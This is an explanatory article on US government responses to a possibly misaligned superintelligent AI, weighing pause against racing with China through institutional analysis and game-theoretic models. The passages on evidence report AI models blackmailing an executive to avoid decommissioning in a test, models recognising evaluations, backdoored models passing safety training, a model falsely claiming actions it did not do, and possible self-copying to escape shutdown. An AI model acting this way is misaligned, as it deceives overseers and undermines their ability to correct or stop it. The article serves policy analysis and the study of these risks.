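# Government responses to superintelligence risk: how national security officials might weigh a misaligned AI against competitive pressure

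## What officials would be deciding, and who they are

Government responses to superintelligence risk are the measures a state could take when a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers or operators set. The problem is hardest when a rival is close behind. Suppose a US company reports signs that its strongest system is misaligned, and engineers inside and outside the company disagree about what the signs mean. Intelligence analysts estimate that a Chinese developer is some months behind. Officials have to advise the President whether the company should carry on, stop or do something in between, probably before the engineers agree.

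No state is publicly known to have faced this choice. Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, described a simpler version to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the government would do if a leading lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre's scenario assumes that the model works as advertised. If it might be misaligned, officials would also be unsure whose purposes it would serve.

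### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive domains. The line between them is blurred in practice. Mitre's definition of AGI includes both "human-level" and "superhuman-level" systems, so much of what RAND researchers write about AGI also applies to superintelligence. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that participants' advice in RAND's AGI crisis exercises depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be.

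Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that is acting against their intentions. The usual account of how this could happen, which Mitre repeats, is that a system pursuing almost any objective has a reason to resist being turned off, because it cannot reach the objective if it isn't running. A misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is a dangerous product, but officials lose most of the options below once the operators can no longer switch it off.

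First-mover advantage is what a state gains by having AGI or superintelligence before its rival rather than after. Mitre's example is a cyber capability that could in one strike disable an enemy's means of retaliating. He also cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If the same is true of AI, a few months' delay matters less than officials may fear.

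The US government now uses the similar term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. Under Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses the existing statutory definition of AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives humans have set. Spam filters would seem to qualify. The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

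Agencies have adopted the term quickly. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and kept the same programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Researchers still use the single word "superintelligence" in its older sense. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, uses "Super Intelligence" in a third sense, only for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". That is much narrower than the executive order's definition and looser than the researchers'. A memo about "Super Intelligence risk" could therefore concern anything from a faulty chatbot to a system nobody can shut down.

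### What evidence would reach them

News of misalignment could reach an official through test results, an incident, a whistleblower or the developer's own report. None of these is likely to settle whether the system is misaligned. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, explains why. Developers train neural networks on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so engineers cannot read the code to find out what a system will do. They have to infer its objectives largely from its behaviour, and two different objectives can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

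The CNAS paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to run obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The agent did well until the researchers moved the coin. It then ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right, not to get the coin. No one could have seen the difference from its training record. In another case, people trained a robot arm by watching it through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

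Tests on language models are also difficult to interpret. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic, a US developer, placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. In one scenario a model learned that it was about to be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers accepted that a real deployment would seldom present so many cues at once. CNAS answers that failure in a contrived scenario is still failure and limits what a developer can promise about ordinary ones. Both points are fair, and an official could use either to support a decision already made.

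A clean test result is also hard to interpret. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, misbehaviour became more common. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the result is evidence that tests can miss such a fault, but it is weak evidence of how often one arises by accident.

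Incidents have the advantage that nobody staged them. CNAS cites milder cases from near-normal use, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 inventing citations and claiming to have done things that its written reasoning showed it had not. The more serious incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their operators' control, came after the paper. But officials still have to work out what caused an incident. A model that an adversary has tampered with may behave much like one that training has misaligned, and either can pass at first for an ordinary unreliable product. The remedies differ, since more capability tends to help an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one better at the wrong task. If the cause is tampering, the official has a counter-intelligence problem, possibly with the same rival who is months behind.

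Whistleblowers can describe what a company does not disclose, although they often know more about how it operates than about how its models work internally. The newspaper Eastern Eye reported that David Robinson, a former safety leader at OpenAI, called the company's culture "broken" after leaving and said it was not moving carefully enough. Such criticism is a reason to scrutinize a company's assurances, but a cabinet secretary could not tell from it whether a particular system is misaligned.

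That leaves the developer, which has the fullest information but also a strong reason to play down trouble, since hundreds of billions of dollars in company valuations depend on visible progress. A developer that reports a problem against its own interest probably deserves more belief than one that reports no problems, but officials would struggle to check either account. Verification is hard even with full access to a finished model, so CNAS recommends methods that let outsiders confirm how a developer trained a model without seeing its trade secrets.

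Officials can also make evidence of misalignment less reliable. Many models write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, and for some models this reasoning has included a stated intention to deceive. If agencies penalise developers for such passages, developers may train models to stop producing them without removing the tendency to deceive.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, and CNAS singles out two kinds of system for which a mistake may be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer modify it or turn it off. A model that helps build its successors might pass its faults on to them, for instance through the training data it generates.

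### RAND's five problems

Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd sort the security consequences of AGI into five problems:

- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as the disabling cyber strike described above.
- Systemic shifts in power. Wide adoption of AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring those who hide over those who seek, and so alter the global balance even without a single decisive weapon.
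- Non-experts with dangerous weapons. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step in making a weapon of mass destruction. Knowing the steps is not the same as carrying them out, but Mitre notes that advances in related fields are making execution easier.
- Artificial entities. A system might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, and might be misaligned or beyond control.
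- Instability. The pursuit of AGI might bring on a conflict before anyone has it, since states will act on what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions.

The disputed report from the developer belongs to the fourth problem, but any response to it affects the others. Mitre stressed in a talk summarised by NSI (2025), a research firm, that progress against one of the risks could make another worse. If officials stop the system to investigate, the rival has time to find a wonder weapon first. If they speed up to prevent that, they have less time to understand the system, and a rival who sees the acceleration may decide to strike or to cut corners too.

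The conflict extends to measures that look purely defensive. Rapid adoption of AI by the armed forces is the natural response to a systemic shift in power, but it gives AI systems access to more data, to command networks and to the open internet, and each of these increases the damage a misaligned system could do. Restricting a powerful model to a small group of cleared users keeps it from would-be weapon makers, but it also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice that something is wrong with the model and makes it harder for a foreign government to tell whether the United States has really paused.

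### Who decides in Washington

The President would make the final decision. The recommendation would normally come from the Principals Committee, the National Security Council's cabinet-level committee, which RAND simulates in its exercises. Its members run large departments and few of them could judge an alignment test unaided, so much depends on who briefs them. The committee also might not get to deliberate fully. Predd and colleagues report that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual processes.

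The Department of Defense would take part in the decision as a customer for the technology. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence concerns the adoption of military AI in general and does not bind anyone in a crisis over one system, but it indicates the department's starting position. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to set up a senior committee on advanced AI policy.

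The intelligence agencies would estimate how far behind the rival is and whether it has stolen anything that would close the gap. Their director, Jay Clayton, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI described in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These agencies exist mainly to find out what foreigners are doing, but in this case half of the information they need would be on an American company's servers.

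The civilian body with the most relevant skills is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for national security risks. CNAS recommended in March 2026 that CAISI's work include alignment. An Associated Press story, published in Spanish by El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its safety assessments.

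The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the center to gain standing and perhaps money. Both could be right. A warning from the center might reach the President sooner but carry less weight with anyone who doubts the center's independence.

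The companies would still hold most of the information. One challenge for government is that it is not developing the technology, as Mitre (2025) observed in recorded remarks on his testimony. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for working with developers (EDUCAUSE Review, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). It encourages them to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Access tied to a release date is of limited use here, because a company can run a system internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

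### The options

Officials could let the company continue, perhaps under tighter restrictions. One way to test those restrictions is what CNAS calls a control evaluation, in which evaluators assume the model is misaligned, give a team of humans the access it would have, and see whether the safeguards catch them. Letting the company continue would cause the least delay, but a superintelligent system might find a way past the safeguards that the human team did not.

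Slowing unilaterally means delaying training or use during the investigation, without a promise that the rival will do the same. If the pause is shorter than the United States' lead, the country will still be ahead when it ends. But officials would have only an estimate of the lead, and nobody could tell them with confidence how long it would take to find and repair the fault.

An agreement with the rival would ease that pressure, provided both sides believe in the danger and can check each other's conduct. In the RAND exercise, participants who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente. But negotiation takes time, and American officials would have to decide how much to disclose about a system whose faults they do not yet understand.

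The government could also hinder the rival by tightening controls on the export of AI chips or, at the extreme, by sabotaging its data centres. Success would lengthen the lead and make a pause at home safer. But it would also worsen the instability that Mitre describes, and a government that has just suffered sabotage is unlikely to make an agreement.

Finally, Washington could take control of the project by nationalising it or putting officials in charge of its decisions. Officials would then no longer have to rely on the company's word, but they would still have to answer the technical question, and the people best able to do that mostly work in the private sector. CNAS suggests giving such experts security clearances in advance so that the government can call on them in a crisis.

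A government might combine these options by slowing its own project while hindering its rival's. Some of the useful work has to be done in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on making the AI ecosystem more resilient and countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. A country that had done so could accept a longer pause, because coming second would do it less harm.

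## What game theory says about racing and pausing

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have applied it to AI development since at least 2013, first to competing teams and later to states such as the United States and China. Their models show which beliefs would make racing or pausing the sensible choice, and that a small change in those beliefs can reverse that choice, but none of them predicts what a government would do.

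### One official's break-even

Suppose an official in Washington wants to avoid two outcomes. If any AI system escapes human control, whoever built it, the loss is C. If the rival builds its system first and keeps it under control, the loss is R. If the United States builds a controlled system first, there is no loss. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

The rival has a 10 percent chance of being first if the United States races and a 30 percent chance if it slows. The American system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control if the country races and a 5 percent chance if it slows. The rival's system has a 15 percent chance of escaping in either case.

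| | Chance that someone loses control | Chance that the rival wins with a controlled system |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 15% | 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5% |
| Slowing | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 8% | 0.3 × 0.85 = 25.5% |

Slowing lowers the chance of losing control by 7 percentage points and raises the chance of a controlled rival victory by 17. If C is how bad losing control would be and R is how bad a controlled rival victory would be, slowing is the better choice when 0.07C is greater than 0.17R, or when C is more than about 2.4 times R. An official should therefore slow if they think loss of control would end humanity and Chinese dominance would be bad but survivable, and race if they think the two are about equally bad.

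In this example, a more careless rival weakens the case for slowing. Slowing makes the rival's system more likely to arrive first, so the added risk from that system offsets some of the danger the United States removes from its own. If the rival's system has a 30 percent chance of escaping instead of 15, slowing reduces the total chance of losing control by only 4 percentage points, and the break-even value of C rises to 3.5 R. If the rival's figure were 50 percent, slowing would not reduce the total chance at all, and no value of C could justify it.

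The size of the lead matters at least as much. If slowing would raise the rival's chance of being first to only 20 percent, the break-even falls to about 1.1 R. An intelligence estimate of how far behind the rival is could therefore determine whether officials choose to slow down, even if nobody's view of the technical risk changed.

### The RAND model

The official's calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice as a game between two countries. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and neither knows what the other has picked. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

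- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of coming second, for instance from adopting what the other country has developed.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the added danger, including loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. Both countries bear it if either of them accelerates.

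Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The country does better to accelerate if the gain is larger than c, and to stay at the baseline pace if it is smaller.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for one value of c below 2.4 and one above it. The game is symmetric, so the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

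| Choices | Expected payoff | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Rival accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 4 | 3 |

When c = 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6.4 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 4 by accelerating and 1.6 by holding back. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 4, although both would get 6 if they held back. A promise to hold back would not help, since each would gain by breaking it.

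When c = 3, the game is a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Caution is now stable because accelerating against a cautious rival yields 5.4, less than the 6 from staying cautious.

Which outcome occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. With c = 3, a country gains 0.6 by holding back if its rival also holds back, and loses 2.4 if the rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that the rival will too. The confidence it needs is 2.4 divided by c, so at c = 10 it is 24 percent. Holding back is easier to justify when the danger is greater, or when verification makes a country more confident that its rival will also hold back.

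But once the rival has accelerated, holding back is never worthwhile, however great the danger. The payoffs are then 6 − c for accelerating and 3.6 − c for holding back, so accelerating is better by 2.4 whatever the value of c. The country loses c in either case, so by holding back it would give up its chance of being first without becoming any safer.

The finding that unilateral restraint is pointless comes from how the model assigns the danger, so it shouldn't be taken as a general lesson of game theory. In the official's example, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a slower American project makes the world safer whenever the Americans win. In the RAND model, one accelerating country brings the full harm on everyone, even if the cautious country wins the race. Abraham and colleagues say later work could relax this assumption. If a second country's acceleration added further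 harm, holding back alone would be the better choice once that added harm exceeded 2.4.

In the same formula, a government could raise B, and so reduce the temptation to race, by making second place less damaging. The resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller propose would do this. If B is 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and a c of 2 is then enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

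### Repeated choices and retaliation

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds. If AGI arrives in a round, the payoffs are those in the table. Otherwise, each country receives an interim return from ordinary progress, such as better products, and chooses again.

In the simplest case, each country picks one pace and keeps to it. With c = 2, accelerating alone is worth 0.4 more than joint caution if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent in each round, interim returns from caution need to be only about 0.04 higher per round to offset this. But they may not be higher, because a country that accelerates could well get useful products sooner, which would add to the incentive to accelerate.

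Retaliation has a larger effect. Suppose both countries hold back, on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Ignoring interim returns, with c still at 2 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in each round, a country that keeps to the arrangement has an expected payoff of 6. A country that breaks it has an advantage only in the one round before its rival reacts. After that both are racing, and the added danger remains. Its expected payoff is 6 − 2 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 4.24, compared with 6.4 in a single-round game. Under these assumptions, the threat makes restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the chance of arrival in any one round is below about 83 percent.

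A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If that takes a year and AGI might well arrive within the year, retaliation comes too late. Cooperation also fails in a standard prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so each country would accelerate in it, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first.

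Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine detection more closely. They model two companies, but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, and can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI stays within the level that this knowledge can make safe. When its AI exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

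A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. When both slow together, each loses some growth but is spared some harm from the other's progress, so the net sacrifice depends on α − β. A company that slows alone gives up the full α. This produces two cut-offs for the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
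- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria, much as in the coordination game.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of circumstances is not. A company that is ahead would do better to hold back for a while even against a rival that never slows.

The last finding differs from RAND's because the danger here depends on the most capable system in existence. A leader that pauses stops the danger from growing until its rival catches up, so its restraint has some value by itself. Faster safety research also helps by lowering the cut-offs. With α = 2 and β = 1, they are 0.5 and 1 when safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths.

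Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies keep new systems internal for a time, so that a rival learns of a breach only after a delay. During the delay, the company that broke the arrangement builds a permanent lead. When the hazard is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is above the upper cut-off, restraint can last whatever the delay, and when it is below the lower cut-off, restraint fails even if rivals detect a breach almost immediately. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. For a government, the equivalent would be an intelligence service that can tell within weeks whether a foreign laboratory has resumed training.

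### When pausing alone is rational

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

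Danger rises with enmity between teams and, in most cases, with the number of teams. It falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. Surprisingly, information can increase the danger, because a team that knows its rival is just behind also knows that cutting corners might decide the race. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and their capability can vary over twice the range that their safety can. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

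This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. They learn only how tempting it is to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use information to detect a breach and respond to it. Better intelligence about a rival is therefore most useful to a government that can offer restraint in return for restraint, and it may make a government that can only speed up more dangerous.

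Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, build on Armstrong's model and apply it to two states. Each either races or pauses. Four variables determine which is better:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
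- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1, and can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and that pausing carries none. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Median estimates for human extinction are often near 5 percent, and the figure from an earlier survey was 31 percent for bad and extremely bad outcomes combined. Fifteen percent is a reasonable choice within that range, but it does not measure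 how much danger racing adds.

Depending on the variables, the two states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both race. Each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it.
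- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.

Under the paper's formulas, a joint pause between two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6. Pausing while the rival races cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 percent to 18 percent, so it becomes rational only when C reaches about 8.9. Between those values the states are in Trust, where pausing is rational only if the rival also pauses.

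A clear lead changes this considerably. Suppose the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. It should pause alone once C exceeds about 1.4. Its rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, so the result between those values is Subversion. Above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the rival does, and the rival's best response is to pause too. If the model is roughly right, a country that is well ahead and very worried can reasonably pause first, and doing so may lead its rival to pause as well.

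Some of the numbers depend on how the paper models the race. It uses the same 15 percent for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Doubling the figure to 30 percent makes a joint pause between equal states stable at a C of about 0.6, but makes pausing alone rational only at a C above 21. The threshold for pausing alone is probably so much higher because the formula also gives the racing state a larger head start, since more danger should not by itself make caution less sensible.

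The "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is closer to a slow, careful project than to a ban. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence and does so safely. A real halt would postpone the prize as well as the danger, and the model has no payoff for that outcome.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on frontier AI risks by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Public concern does not show that officials put C above the thresholds, and Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

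Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Their affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's inputs, though it does not affect the algebra. RAND's study also received philanthropic money, including gifts from Open Philanthropy, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

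### Sabotage

A government can also try to slow its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment and proliferation.

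Root's finding on repeated play is the opposite of what Abraham and colleagues found, but both can be correct. Repetition lets countries reward restraint, but it also lets them get stuck in retaliation, and repeated games usually have many stable outcomes. Repetition alone is therefore a weak reason to expect cooperation.

An equilibrium of mutual sabotage also requires sabotage that works. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible. If attacks on data centres do little lasting damage, countries have less to gain from them, and their choice of how fast to develop AI matters more.

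### Assumptions behind the models

RAND's model and Roussel's both treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices, but American developers cooperate with Washington only voluntarily. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election every four years may choose differently from a state weighing its long-term interest.

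*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a game in which the players are three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they put into research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears.

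The inputs, including the 75 percent, are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrative. Gan also sets the strength of competition between laboratories so that they race at an assumed speed, so the model is not independent evidence of how strong that competition is. The point about partial restraint is still relevant to the official, because persuading the company with the suspect system to stop would not amount to an American pause if its domestic competitors carried on. The accord on AI safety controls that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not restrain those competitors, because it sets no limit on speed.

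In most of the models, both sides also hold the same beliefs about the danger. Suppose Washington believes c is 3 in the RAND game while Beijing believes it is 2. Washington would hold back if it expected Beijing to do the same. But by its own estimate, Beijing does better by accelerating, whether or not Washington holds back. If Washington knows this, it accelerates too. One sceptical government is enough to start a race that both would prefer to avoid. A sceptical government also has a motive to profess concern, since it would gain most if only the other side slowed. A rival's statements about AI risk are therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

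Nobody can measure the payoffs precisely enough to tell which game applies. The term c is an expected loss, the size of a catastrophe multiplied by how much acceleration raises the chance of it. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 on a scale where being first is worth 10, then c is 2 when acceleration adds 2 percentage points to the risk and 3 when it adds 3. That one percentage point separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game. The alignment tests available to officials cannot measure risk that finely, and experts who agreed on the risk could still disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be.

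RAND's model and Roussel's, like the official's example, also end when the first system arrives. In practice, the side that comes second may go on to build its own. Unless the winner can prevent that, a careless rival remains dangerous even after losing the race, which somewhat weakens the argument that one must race to keep such a rival from finishing first.

Finally, the models assume that players respond to payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on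 the group.

The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90 percent maximum would play more safely than those facing 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

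These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the main predictions failed, and the participants were not officials. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would endanger both sides. But if officials behave similarly, news that the rival is catching up could affect their decision more than a higher estimate of the danger.

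## The strategic case for racing and the case against it

Whether racing makes sense in these models depends on what officials believe about the technology and the rival. Those who favour racing generally believe four things:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain an advantage that lasts.
2. The rival will pursue superintelligence whatever the United States does.
3. A victory for the rival would be worse than the danger that speed adds.
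4. A state that is well ahead can later spend part of its lead on safety.

Advocates of racing conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can. They argue that a country with a lead can later slow down and use the time to make its AI safe. This argument matters most when officials suspect misalignment, because it allows someone who takes that danger seriously to still favour speed.

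Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses both and argues against racing.

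### How long an advantage would last

The case for a lasting advantage starts from the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, with each system helping to design a successor that is better at designing the next. A state that was a few months ahead when this process began might be far ahead by the time its rival reached the same point. Aschenbrenner and others fear that such a state could find and destroy its adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The adversary would then have no nuclear deterrent, and the winner could keep its advantage by force.

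The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a threatened state would have countermeasures even if it had no AGI of its own:

| What the leading state might attempt | How the other state could respond |
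|---|---|
| Hack into nuclear command systems | Cut the systems off from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed codes |
| Locate and destroy all submarines, bombers and mobile launchers | Add decoys, keep bombers airborne and hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits |
| Shoot down every missile | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle small bombs into the country or send undersea drones to its ports |

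The defender can deter an attack just by leaving the attacker in doubt, because the attacker would need almost complete success in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never rehearse. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and it has not given them up despite American superiority. By the same reasoning, a country that grew immensely rich through AGI could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear power.

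Fearon accepts that the first country to build AGI might gain some advantage. AGI could improve the targeting of conventional weapons, which might help China to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countermeasures also take time to build, and some are dangerous, such as missiles that nobody can recall after launch. He identifies no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

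Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But Fearon has a good reply to anyone who argues for racing because superintelligence would have unlimited powers. If superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, no system of accountability would be strong enough for citizens to trust even their own government with it.

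The speed at which the technology arrives also matters. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. New drugs would still need trials, and new weapons would still need factories. If he is right, a threatened state would probably have time to adapt. A sudden jump in capability would leave it much less time.

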